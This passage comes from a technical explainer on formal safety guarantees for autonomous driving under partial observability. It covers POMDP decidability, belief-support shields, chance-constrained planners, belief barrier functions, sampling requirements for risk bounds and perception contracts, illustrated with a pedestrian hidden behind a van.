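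These theorems rule out a program that works for every POMDP, but many POMDPs, including the van example, are easy to solve. The proof also relies on extremely long plans. Rote estimates that a plan must contain about $5 \times 4^{m^2}$ copies of an $m$-step record, which is nearly six quadrillion copies for a machine that stops after five steps. No car has to plan that far ahead, so the practical obstacle is computing time.

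### What algorithms can still answer

Small changes to the question make it answerable. The table includes results that Fijalkow and colleagues review, as well as results from *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012).

| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
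|---|---|
| Can a policy earn a target total within a fixed number of steps? | yes (PSPACE-complete) |
| Can a policy reach the goal with probability 1? | yes (EXPTIME-complete) |
| Can policies reach the goal with probabilities as close to 1 as desired? | no |
| What is the highest probability of reaching the goal, approximately? | no |
| What is the highest probability of avoiding bad states forever, approximately? | yes |
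| What is the highest discounted total reward, approximately? | yes |
| Can a controller with a given amount of memory meet a target cost? | yes (NP-hard) |

For a car, the most natural change to the problem is to add a deadline. With a fixed number of steps there are only finitely many plans, so a program could in principle try them all. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this version is hard to solve, but that solving it takes only a modest amount of memory.

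An algorithm can also determine whether a POMDP has a policy that succeeds with probability exactly 1, but no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether policies can get arbitrarily close to 1. The first problem is EXPTIME-complete, so solving it takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) gives an example of policies that get arbitrarily close to 1 in a model with three states, two of which look the same. A policy that repeats one action $n$ times and then switches to another earns an expected total reward of $1 - (1/2)^n$. Ten repetitions earn about 0.999 and twenty earn about 0.999999, but no number of repetitions earns 1.

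Madani and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy avoids bad states with a probability above an exact threshold. But *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) notes that the proofs against approximating the highest probability of reaching a goal do not apply to the lowest probability of reaching a bad state, and Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2025 result that an algorithm can approximate the latter for every POMDP. So a program could approximate the car's best chance of never colliding to any precision, but not its best chance of eventually arriving.

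A designer can also limit the policy's memory. A *finite-memory controller* is a diagram of nodes, each with an action, and arrows that determine the next node from the observation. At the van, a controller with four nodes could watch one frame, then a second, then drive on if both were empty and creep forward otherwise. Once the designer fixes the controller, no choices remain, and a program can calculate the collision probability by solving linear equations. For this controller, starting from a 5% belief that a pedestrian is there, it is

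$$0.05 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.16\%.$$

The four factors are the chance that a pedestrian is there, the chances that the detector misses her in each frame, and the chance that she steps out. If the detector catches only 30% of hidden pedestrians, their product is 0.49%, so the proof is only as reliable as the detection rate in the model.

Checking one controller is quick, but finding the best one is hard because there are so many. With four actions and two observations, there are about 17 million deterministic controllers with four nodes and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ with eight. Vlassis and colleagues proved that the search remains NP-hard if the controller may also choose its actions at random, which can improve its results. If a search at one size fails, a larger controller might still work. Chatterjee and Chmelík note that the general problem remains undecidable if the controller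 may have any finite amount of memory.

The worst of these results do not apply to some types of POMDP. *Revelations* (2024) and Asadi and colleagues study models in which the sensors sometimes reveal the exact state. If every visit to a state has some chance of revealing it, even the highest probability of reaching a goal can be approximated in exponential time. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating long-run average rewards in these models is EXPTIME-complete. Road traffic does not fit this type well, because each frame would need some chance of revealing everything, including other drivers' intentions. In the van example, neither of the detector's outputs settles whether anyone is there.

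Fijalkow and colleagues found another type of POMDP for which they can approximate the probability of reaching a goal. In these models, the current state, the action and the observation determine the next state, so once a decision-maker knows the state, the decision-maker always knows it afterwards. The van example has this property as long as the pedestrian stays where she is. It lacks the property if people can walk up behind the van unseen, because an empty frame then doesn't show whether someone has arrived.

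### Why a discounted sum is not a collision probability

Most of the online planners described earlier multiply rewards at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and this discounting makes approximation possible. With a discount factor of 0.95, a collision 135 steps ahead counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 and a collision ends the drive, a planner that ignores all collisions beyond that point misjudges the total penalty by less than 1. At five decisions per second, it needs to plan only 27 seconds ahead for this accuracy.

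The same discounting makes the result unsuitable as a safety figure. A plan that is certain to crash after 50 steps, or ten seconds, has a discounted collision cost of

$$0.95^{50} \times 1000 \approx 77.$$

A plan with a 10% chance of crashing immediately and no risk afterwards has a cost of 100, so a discounted planner prefers the plan that is certain to crash in ten seconds. In practice, the planner replans several times a second and may find a way to avoid the crash in that time, but the calculated cost does not guarantee that it will.

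A discounted sum can only underestimate the probability of a collision. If a collision has a reward of 1 and the discounted total is 0.001 with $\gamma = 0.95$, the true probability is at least 0.1%. With a deadline of 50 steps it is at most $0.001 / 0.95^{50}$, or 1.3%, and with no deadline it could be much higher. To get the true probability, a designer has to set $\gamma$ to 1, so that a collision counts equally whenever it happens. Without a deadline, the designer then faces the undiscounted problems in the table.

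### Certainty from belief supports

A proof that a collision is impossible depends only on which states the belief treats as possible (its support), not on how probable they are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses the theorem that if a policy can reach the goal and avoid bad states with certainty from one belief, some policy can do so from every belief with the same support.

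The support has its own version of Bayes' rule, without the numbers. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the support $B$ becomes

$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}.$$

The program lists every state that could follow from the present support and deletes those that could not have produced the observation. It can then work out from which supports the car can stay safe:

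1. It lists every support that contains no bad state.
2. For each support on the list, it looks for an action after which every possible observation leads to another support on the list. If there is no such action, it deletes the support.
3. It repeats the second step until it has nothing left to delete.

The supports that remain form the *winning region*. For a reach-avoid property, the program must also delete supports from which the car can no longer be guaranteed to reach the goal. This rules out a car that stays safe by never moving.

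A *shield* blocks unsafe actions, here any action that could take the car out of the winning region. Another program, such as a planner or a neural network, chooses among the remaining actions. The shield's designer needs to know which events are possible but not how probable they are. For a shield that only avoids bad states, the model can include events that never happen, as long as it includes every event that can. The extra events only make the shield more cautious. A shield that must also preserve a path to the goal needs the exact list of possible events, because an event that can't happen might appear to provide a path.

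### The shield at the van

The support at the van starts as {present, absent}. The detector can miss a pedestrian or raise a false alarm, so either state can produce an empty frame or a report. Neither output rules out a state, so the support stays the same however long the car watches.

The shield then blocks driving on, which could lead to a collision because the pedestrian may be there and may step out, but it allows slowing or creeping. If the pedestrian stays where she is, 20 empty frames in a row reduce the belief that she is there to below one in a billion, but the shield still blocks driving on. The car can speed up only after it has crept forward far enough to see the whole space, which removes "present" from the support.

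The worst-case planner reached the same conclusion without a detector. A detector helps the support method only if one of its outputs has zero probability in some state. If the designer sets the probability of missing a pedestrian to zero, one empty frame is enough to rule out a pedestrian behind the van. The proof then holds only for a detector that never misses a pedestrian, and no real detector is that reliable.

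The winning region therefore depends on which probabilities the designer sets to exactly zero. If the model gives every oncoming car a one-in-a-billion chance of swerving into the autonomous car's path too late for it to react, no support on a two-way road belongs to the winning region. The designer has to either rule such events out, much as RSS does by assuming limits on other drivers' behaviour, or accept a small probability of collision and cap it with a chance constraint. Ruling events out is harder with neural networks because they rarely give any output zero probability, which complicates tests of these shields on learned perception.

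Support tracking could have helped in Tempe. If the model had allowed for a pedestrian with a bicycle to be labelled "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle", the changing labels would not have removed "pedestrian walking across" from the support. A shield would have had to plan for the pedestrian from the first detection, but it would also have had to brake for many vehicles and harmless objects with the same labels. Uber's one-second delay was a response to this kind of false alarm.

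### Experiments with shields

Carr, Junges and colleagues tested their shields on six small grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states. In one, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. In another, it must escape a faster robot that it can see only at close range. Storm took 2 to 167 seconds to build each shield. Programs then learned each task by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by rewards.

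| Setting | Violations while learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The figures for learning are averages across the six tasks, over 5,000 attempts with at most one violation each. Without a shield, about 63% of the attempts ended in a violation. The zero violations with a shield were expected because the shields came from correct models of the worlds, so these results confirm that the software works but do not test the assumptions. The results from gradually switching off the shield are more informative because they show that an agent can learn to avoid most, but not all, of the violations a shield prevents.

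The shields also improved learning in several tasks, because agents that avoided early failure had more chances to find the goal. In the maze, an agent acting at random hit a trap after about 12 steps on average without a shield, and reached the exit in about 47 steps with one. But a shield only blocks actions, so the agent must still choose good ones. In the escape task, a shielded agent acting at random reached the door in only 8% of attempts.

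In that task, the agent can also scan the whole grid instead of moving, which has the same role as creeping at the van. At one point the shield blocked two directions, and the agent scanned, which shrank its support. In another task, a rover had to reach its goal without running out of fuel. When time was very short, an agent without a shield did better because it risked running out, while the shield made the other agent go back to recharge.

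### Splitting the model

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) builds shields for larger models by dividing each model into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each part includes the states just beyond its border, so its shield can block moves into bad states there. The combined shield allows an action only if all the smaller shields allow it, and the paper proves that no action allowed this way can lead to a bad state.

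| Task | States in the full model | Time for one shield | Largest part | Time with parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Maze | 401 | over 100,000 s | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Escape | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Interception | 49,235 | over 100,000 s | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Among the models whose full size the paper lists, the largest that a single shield could handle has 10,368 states, and the largest for the divided method has 49,235, about five times as many. The paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude. The true gain may be more than fivefold, because the divided method also produced a shield for a version of the escape task that was too large to build whole.

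The maze was the hardest task for its size. More than a day of computing failed to produce a single shield for 401 maze states, while one for 10,368 states of the escape task took 25 minutes. In the maze, the agent sees only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither, so very many sets of positions remain possible. With $n$ states there are up to $2^n - 1$ supports, and the number that can occur depends on how much the sensors miss, so occlusion makes this kind of proof harder.

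### Bounds on a probability

Supports are not enough to prove that the car succeeds with a probability of, say, 99%. To check such a threshold, a model checker has to work with beliefs, and there are infinitely many of them. PRISM and Storm therefore compute an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable probability, as Fijalkow and colleagues describe. Norman, Parker and Zou worked on PRISM's method in 2017, and Bork and colleagues worked on Storm's.

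The upper bound can come from a grid of selected beliefs. Suppose the car has to get past the van by a deadline. Slowing always avoids a collision but misses the deadline in 1% of cases, so it succeeds with probability 99%. Driving on always meets the deadline and succeeds with probability $1 - 0.2b$, where $b$ is the belief that someone is there. At a belief of 4%, driving on is the best choice and succeeds with probability 99.2%.

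Suppose that the program has worked out the best success probability only at beliefs of 0 and 10%, where it is 100% and 99%. A belief of 4% is a mixture of the two, with weights of 60% and 40%. The same mixture of the success probabilities gives

$$0.6 \times 100\% + 0.4 \times 99\% = 99.6\%.$$

This value is never lower than the car's best possible chance of success. It is the chance the car would have if it were told which of the two beliefs was right before choosing a plan, and extra information never makes the best plan worse.

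Any policy gives a lower bound, since the best policy does at least as well. Always slowing, for example, gives a lower bound of 99%. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* develops lower bounds of this kind. The simplest way to compute one is to explore beliefs up to some limit and count every unexplored future as a failure.

The true value therefore lies between 99% and 99.6%. The program can report that a suitable policy exists if the requirement is 98.5%, and that none exists if it is 99.7%. A requirement of 99.3% falls between the bounds, so the program has to refine the grid. Adding a belief of 5%, where the best success probability is 99%, lowers the upper bound to 99.2%, which shows that no policy meets the requirement.

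This is useful because both bounds hold whenever the program stops. But for some POMDPs the gap between them never closes, and the theorem of Madani and colleagues implies that no method can close it for all POMDPs. Barenboim and Indelman's planner also keeps valid bounds throughout its search, but they apply to the expected reward over a fixed number of steps, and they always meet if the planner searches every possible future.

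### From grid worlds to a street

The largest model with a shield and a listed full size has about 49,000 states, though the escape task that was too large to build whole probably has more. A driving scene with two other road users, each in one of 100 possible places, and five possible positions for the car has 50,000. A third road user would raise this to five million, and the scene with ten road users mentioned earlier has $10^{20}$ states before anyone's speed or intention is included. The shields also took minutes or hours to build, while the scene around a car changes every second.

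Designers could build shields in advance for small, recurring situations, such as a crosswalk with one hidden pedestrian, and apply several at once. Bouton's decomposition method similarly splits a scene by pedestrian. But the shields may have no allowed action in common. A shield for a pedestrian ahead might allow only braking, while one for a lorry close behind allows only holding speed, leaving the car with no permitted action. The theorem for divided models shows that the combined shield allows no unsafe action, but it does not guarantee that the car will always have a permitted action.

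Reachable-set planners do a similar calculation fast enough for a moving car because they check a few polygons instead of listing states. But they don't use the detector's evidence or provide probabilities, which are the main reasons for modeling the car as a POMDP.

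## Limiting the probability of a collision while driving

A planner can use the detector's evidence and still treat a collision as more than one cost among others. It keeps the belief and looks for the plan with the highest expected reward, but rejects any plan whose probability of a collision is above a fixed ceiling. Such a ceiling is a *chance constraint*. For a plan of $T$ steps it requires

$$P(s_t \in B \text{ for some } t \le T \mid b, \pi) \le \Delta,$$

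where $B$ is the set of bad states, $b$ the current belief, $\pi$ the policy and $\Delta$ the ceiling. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, note that industries such as aviation already state their requirements as target failure probabilities. The designer picks the target directly and no longer has to find the collision penalty that happens to produce it.

Suppose the limit on the probability of a collision is 0.1% when the car reaches the van. If a pedestrian is hidden there, she steps out with a probability of 20%, so the probability of a collision if the car drives on is a fifth of the probability it assigns to her being there.

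| Empty frames so far | Belief that someone is there | Risk of driving on | Verdict at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | forbidden |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.42% | forbidden |
| 2 | 0.87% | 0.17% | forbidden |
| 3 | 0.36% | 0.07% | allowed |

With a collision penalty of 1,000, the expected-value planner chose to drive on rather than slow down after one empty frame, while the worst-case planner never drove on. A lorry close behind doesn't change the results in the table, because the limit on collision probability doesn't depend on the consequences of a delay.

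These decisions depend on the model. If people can walk up behind the van unseen at the earlier rate of 1% per frame, the risk never falls below about 0.14%, and the car has to creep past no matter how long it has watched. If the detector catches only 30% of hidden pedestrians, the true risk after three empty frames is 0.38%, and the car would need seven empty frames to meet the limit.

A limit of 0.1% is also far too high for real streets, because a car that passed ten such vans a day at that risk would hit someone about once every 100 days.

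### Adding up risk along the tree

A tree search computes the risk of a plan backwards from its last step. Let $p$ be the probability that the next action causes a collision, and $p'$ the probability of a later collision for a car that gets through that action safely. The total is

$$p + (1-p)\,p'.$$

Where several observations can follow, $p'$ is the average of the risks on their branches, weighted by the probability of each observation.

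Suppose passing the van takes two steps, and a hidden pedestrian would step out with a probability of 10% in each. At a belief of 5% that a pedestrian is there, $p$ is 0.5%. If nobody steps out in the first step, the belief drops to 4.5%, so $p'$ is 0.45% and the total is 0.95%.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, make this correction with particles. After each simulated step they delete the particles that have collided and refill the set with copies of the others, since a robot that is still operating must have been safe so far. Moss and colleagues instead assume that a failure now and a failure later are independent, which would give 1.00% here. That slightly overestimates the risk, but the same assumption can also underestimate it. If a hidden pedestrian were certain to step out in one of the two steps,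 with either step equally likely, the true risk would be 5% and the independence formula would give 4.9%.

### A ceiling on the average

Many planners limit an expected cost instead of a probability. In a *constrained POMDP*, the designer sets a cost budget, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. If a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, and the planner doesn't discount later costs, the expected cost equals the collision probability.

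The budget usually limits only the risk at the initial belief, which is an average over everything the car might observe afterwards. Suppose the budget at the van is 1%. Driving on regardless of what the detector reports has a risk of exactly 1%, so the planner may choose it. In 4.9% of cases the detector reports a pedestrian, and the car drives on with a 12% risk of hitting them. The other 95.1% of cases have a risk of 0.42%, which brings the average to 1%.

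Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In their example, a rover chooses between two tunnels, and its expected damage may be at most 5. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would do damage of 10. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected damage in tunnel A is 8 if the sensor indicates rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The average is 5, which is within the limit, so the optimal policy enters tunnel A even when the sensor indicates rocks.

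Replanning helps only partly. A planner that replans after the warning takes the other tunnel, but it chose its earlier actions assuming it wouldn't. In a small version of the problem, a replanning method averaged a reward of 6.1, while a planner that accounted for the later constraint from the start averaged 10.

Ho and colleagues apply the budget at every belief the policy can reach, after subtracting the expected cost of the actions already taken. Applied this way, a 1% budget lets the car at the van drive on after an empty frame but not after a report.

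The paper compared the two kinds of budget on six small problems. A near-optimal planner for ordinary constrained POMDPs exceeded the budget on 36% to 75% of its runs, while ARCS, the paper's own planner, never did. In three problems about collecting rocks, ARCS earned 2%, 37% and 39% less reward than the other planner. Some of that loss probably comes from slower search, because ARCS also earned less on one of these problems when the budget was too large to matter. Both planners had up to five minutes to compute a policy in advance, so neither result is much evidence of how they would perform in a moving car.

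### Searching under a ceiling

Jongmin Lee and colleagues brought cost limits to online search in 2018. Their planner, cost-constrained POMCP, searches for the plan that maximizes $V_R - \lambda V_C$, the expected reward minus the expected cost weighted by $\lambda$. *C-MCTS* (2023) explains that the planner updates $\lambda$ with every simulation, raising it if the estimated cost at the root of the search tree is above the limit and lowering it if the estimate is below. In effect, the planner adjusts its own collision penalty. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) extended the method to continuous actions and observations.

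Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the penalty weight converges only in the limit of infinite search, so a planner that must stop after a fraction of a second may return a plan that exceeds the risk limit. Dangerous actions that the search only tried out also distort its averages, as they did in Bey and colleagues' fog simulation. In one of Zhitnikov and Indelman's simulations, a robot vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit without entering a forbidden area. A planner that tuned its own penalty weight drove as far from the area as it could instead of heading for the exit.

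Their own planner checks each belief before adding it to the tree. If the probability of being safe is below a threshold $\delta$, the planner deletes the action that led there and subtracts that action's results from all the averages above it. The tree therefore contains only actions that have passed the check, no matter when the search stops. They also prove that a variant of the planner converges to the best policy under the constraint.

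The check covers only the observations the search has sampled. At the van, a search that samples 20 possible detector outputs for the first frame has a 37% chance of drawing no report. Zhitnikov and Indelman reduce this problem by also checking the belief after the action but before any observation. This belief is an average over all possible observations, so if it is too risky, at least one observation must lead to a belief that is also too risky.

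The threshold applies to each belief separately, so the collision risk over a whole plan can be much larger. With a threshold of 0.1% at each of ten steps, the total risk can reach 1%.

Zhitnikov and Indelman report that their planner's actions were much safer than the baseline's even after very few simulations. Their test problems included the vacuum cleaner, a robot that maps obstacles while locating itself, and a version of Light Dark with a cliff beside the target. They set $\delta$ to 1, so the planner rejected an action if even one particle ended up in danger. This rule is close to the belief-support method of the previous section, but it uses samples instead of a complete list of states. Experiments with this setting don't test how well the planner keeps risk within a limit such as 0.1%.

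In ConstrainedZero, Moss and colleagues train a neural network on simulated runs before the drive to estimate a belief's value, the most promising actions and the probability of failure. The online search then uses these estimates instead of simulating every future to its end.

| Task | Target | Failure rate | Failure rate with a fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark (stop on the target) | 1% | 1% | 66% |
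| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Underground CO₂ storage without leaks | 5% | 5% | 69% |

The last column is for a version that applies the target as a hard limit. The full version adjusts the risk ceiling at each belief during the search. The ceiling rises when an action's estimated risk is above it and falls slightly otherwise. With a target of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The ceiling used to select actions never drops below the target, and at least one action always remains available.

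The loosening clearly helped in these tasks, but it makes the target a goal for training and search rather than a guaranteed limit. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the failure rate may deviate from the target.

A planner with a ceiling on collision risk needs a rule for when every action exceeds it. For example, with a lorry close behind, braking at the van might carry a 0.2% risk of a rear-end collision, while driving on might carry a 0.42% risk of hitting a pedestrian. Zhitnikov and Indelman always let the planner do nothing, which is sensible for a vacuum cleaner but not for a car at 30 mph. A simple rule for the car would be to take the action with the lowest risk and record that it exceeded the ceiling.

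### Barrier functions on beliefs

Tree searches choose an action a few times a second. A *control barrier function* works at a faster level, where it corrects the commands to the motors and brakes. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, and the controller must keep

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -h.$$

If $h$ is the distance in metres to a line the car must not cross, and the controller can set the speed directly, the car may approach at up to 10 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only 1 metre per second from 1 metre away. This limit keeps the car from ever crossing the line. At each moment, a small optimisation finds the permitted command closest to the planner's request.

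Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, apply this rule to the belief instead of the state. They describe the belief as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To keep the probability of being past a line at $d$ below $\Delta$, they use

$$h = d - \mu - z_\Delta\,\sigma,$$

where $z_\Delta$ is about 2.33 for a ceiling of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. A car that knows its position with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres would keep its estimated position 0.93 metres from the line at a ceiling of 0.1%. When measurements stop, $\sigma$ grows and the car has to keep further away.

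The method assumes normally distributed noise of known size in both motion and measurement, and it approximates nonlinear motion and sensor models as linear around the current estimate. Vahs and colleagues tested it on a small quadrotor drone in wind with varying sensor quality. The method was safer than barrier functions that ignored the uncertainty, and it could correct commands up to 1,000 times a second.

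A normal distribution can describe where a visible pedestrian is, but it can't represent a 2.1% chance that a pedestrian exists. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) replaces the normal distribution with particles. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) applies the idea to random finite sets, which can represent an unknown number of objects. The 2023 limit on the probability of a collision also holds only at each moment, not over a whole drive.

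*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) extends the guarantee to a period of time and combines it with reaching a goal. One controller steers towards the goal as though the average of the particles were the true position. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, steers towards places where measurements reduce the uncertainty. A safety filter corrects the result.

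The filter uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a set of samples into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. With 8,000 particles, the filter must keep at least 7,921 of them out of the forbidden region for the whole interval between two measurements to guarantee that the true state stays out with a probability of at least 99%. Over $M$ measurements the guarantee falls to $0.99^M$, which is 61% for 50 measurements. A guarantee of 99.9% over 50 measurements would require limiting the probability of entering the region to 0.002% per interval and using at least 50,000 particles.

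The proof assumes, among other things:

- The particles are independent draws from the correct belief.
- The filter always finds a command that satisfies its constraints.
- A new measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one.

The last assumption fails in the van example. After three empty frames, the belief that a pedestrian is present is 0.36%, and the car is allowed to drive on. If the detector reports a pedestrian in the fourth frame, the belief jumps to 9.7% and the risk of driving on rises to 1.9%. Vahs and colleagues report that no such jump occurred in their experiments, but it would be ordinary for a car near parked vehicles.

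They simulated each of two navigation problems 100 times and counted a run as a success if the robot reached the goal without entering the forbidden region.

| Planner | Light Dark | Locating itself by distance to an antenna |
|---|---|---|
| All three controllers | 99% | 95% |
| Goal controller and safety filter only | 51% | 5% |
| Best constrained tree search | 56% | 0% |

On the antenna problem, the tree searches almost never entered the forbidden region but also never reached the goal. The comparison is not quite equal, because the tree searches maximise reward under a cost budget and Vahs and colleagues had to restate the task in that form. The middle row is better evidence, and it shows that without a controller that gathers information, the filter keeps the robot safe by leaving it stuck.

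In a harder problem, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. It would not have moved if its risk of becoming unsafe between measurements were limited to 1%, so Vahs and colleagues allowed 10%. This guarantees only a 0.5% probability of staying safe for 50 measurements, although the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. They repeated the task on a real platform that floats on air bearings, using 8,000 particles and 50 corrections a second. The work did not involve road traffic.

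### How many samples a ceiling needs

The risk at the van follows from a line of arithmetic. In larger models, planners have to estimate it from simulated futures, and a small risk needs many of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. A run of $n$ successes therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which this probability is below 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for small $p$ gives

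$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a search finds no collision in 500 sampled futures, that thus supports only the claim that the risk is below 0.6%, which is six times the limit at the van. ConstrainedZero had no failures in 100 runs of aircraft collision avoidance, which supports a failure rate below 3%, but the target was 1%. For Light Dark, it had one failure in 100 runs, which supports a rate below 4.7%.

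Verifying that the probability of a collision is below one in ten million takes about 30 million samples with no failures. At a millisecond each, these would take one processor more than eight hours, which is feasible before a drive but not during one. The filter of Vahs and colleagues has a similar limit, because it needs at least ten million particles for the same ceiling.

A planner that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. Driving on after three empty frames has a collision risk of 0.07%, within the 0.1% limit, but 3,000 simulated passes would contain about two collisions on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 12%. To show that the rate is below the limit, an engineer would have to allow some collisions and run tens of thousands of passes.

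The usual remedy is *importance sampling*, the method mentioned earlier for DESPOT's scenarios, which simulates dangerous events more often and gives each one less weight to compensate. After three empty frames at the van, the simulator could put a pedestrian behind it in every run and make her step out half the time instead of 20% of the time. Each collision would then count as $0.0036 \times 0.2/0.5$, or about 0.14% of a collision. About half the runs would end in a collision, so 100 runs would typically estimate the 0.07% risk to within a tenth of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 140,000 runs for the same accuracy.

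This saving depends on knowing which events are dangerous. If the simulator increases only the frequency of pedestrians walking out from behind the van and never generates a cyclist riding out, the estimated collision probability will look precise but be too low.

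## Measuring perception errors and building them into the guarantee

The van example has so far assumed that the detector catches 60% of hidden pedestrians, and several guarantees failed when the true rate was only 30%. Engineers can calculate a radar's range from physics, but they have no formula for the probability that a neural network will detect a head above a bonnet. Some therefore estimate this probability from labelled data, meaning images in which people have recorded what was really there, and account for the remaining uncertainty in the guarantee.

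Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in 60 of 100 labelled images that contain one. The statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact way to turn such a count into a range in 1934. The lower end of their 95% confidence interval is the detection rate at which 60 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 60 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Here the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If the true rate is 50%, one empty frame changes the 5% belief to

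$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.05}{0.50 \times 0.05 + 0.98 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.025}{0.956} \approx 2.6\%,$$

compared with 2.1% for a rate of 60% and 1.6% for a rate of 70%. A designer who wants the belief below 1% before the car drives on needs two empty frames if the rate is certainly 60%. To allow for a rate of 50%, the car must wait for a third frame, because two leave a belief of 1.4%.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Two false alarms in 100 images without a pedestrian give an interval from about 0.2% to 7%. This makes little difference after an empty frame, but after the detector reports a pedestrian, the belief that one is there could be from 27% to 94%, instead of 61%.

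The interval assumes that the images are independent. If they are ten frames of each of ten pedestrians, and the detector tends to repeat its errors on the same pedestrian, the evidence is closer to six successes in ten, which gives an interval from 26% to 88%.

### Error bounds near the training data

Perception software also produces measurements, such as the car's distance from the lane's centre, and a designer needs a limit on how large their errors can be. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) derives one from the idea that a network is reliable near the situations it was trained on and less reliable further away.

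Let $e$ be the perception error and $D$ the distance between the car's present state and the nearest state in the training data. The error satisfies

$$e \le R_0 + S D,$$

where $R_0$ is the largest error on the training data and $S$ is the most that the error can grow per unit of distance. But the error also affects where the car goes, so

$$D \le d + c\,e,$$

where $d$ is how far the car would stray from the training data with perfect perception, and $c$ is how far each unit of error can push it. Together the two inequalities give

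$$e \le \frac{R_0 + S d}{1 - S c},$$

as long as $Sc$ is below 1. With $R_0 = 0.1$ metres, $S = 0.2$, $d = 0.3$ metres and $c = 2$, the error stays below 0.27 metres and the car stays within 0.83 metres of the training data. If $S$ were 0.5, $Sc$ would equal 1 and there would be no limit, because an error could push the car to places where the next error is larger still. The designer can choose a controller with a small $c$, which reacts less strongly to the camera but follows the route less closely.

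Dean and colleagues estimate $S$ by taking many images around each training point, recording the steepest growth in the error and adding a margin. With a grid of ten values per dimension, the number of images needed around each training point rises from 100 for a two-dimensional state to a million for a six-dimensional one.

They tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by steering a simplified vehicle along a fixed route using images from a dashboard camera. Controllers that met the condition on $Sc$ stayed close to the training data. Standard controllers, which treated the network as an ordinary noisy sensor, drifted away from that data until perception failed. The proof assumes that the vehicle's motion is linear and exactly known.

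This kind of bound suits lane keeping better than the van example. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no position error to measure, and a small change in her position can determine whether she is detected, so a useful value of $S$ may not exist.

### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* replaces the single error limit with a set of possible outputs for each state. Angello Astorga and colleagues described the idea in 2023, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) presents case studies of automatic landing by camera. A contract $M$ has to meet two conditions, as Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define them:

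- **Conformance:** in every state $x$ of a chosen safe region, and in all the weather and lighting the designer considers, the network's output belongs to the set $M(x)$.
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any output from $M(x)$, the car stays in the safe region.

Engineers can prove correctness by analysing the controller and the car's motion. They can only test conformance on data, because it concerns the network.

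While driving, the car must infer the state from the output. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse to compute the set of all states that could have produced the current output. The controller acts as though the riskiest state in this set were the true one. If the camera puts the vehicle ahead at 20 metres and the set runs from 16 to 23, the car keeps the speed that suits a gap of 16 metres. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays in the safe region if the contract conforms and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

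Their tests in CARLA combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios in which a car follows its lane behind another vehicle. With exact measurements from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54. With two neural networks reading the camera, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, which had fog or rain, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and these trips took 2.8% longer on average than with exact measurements.

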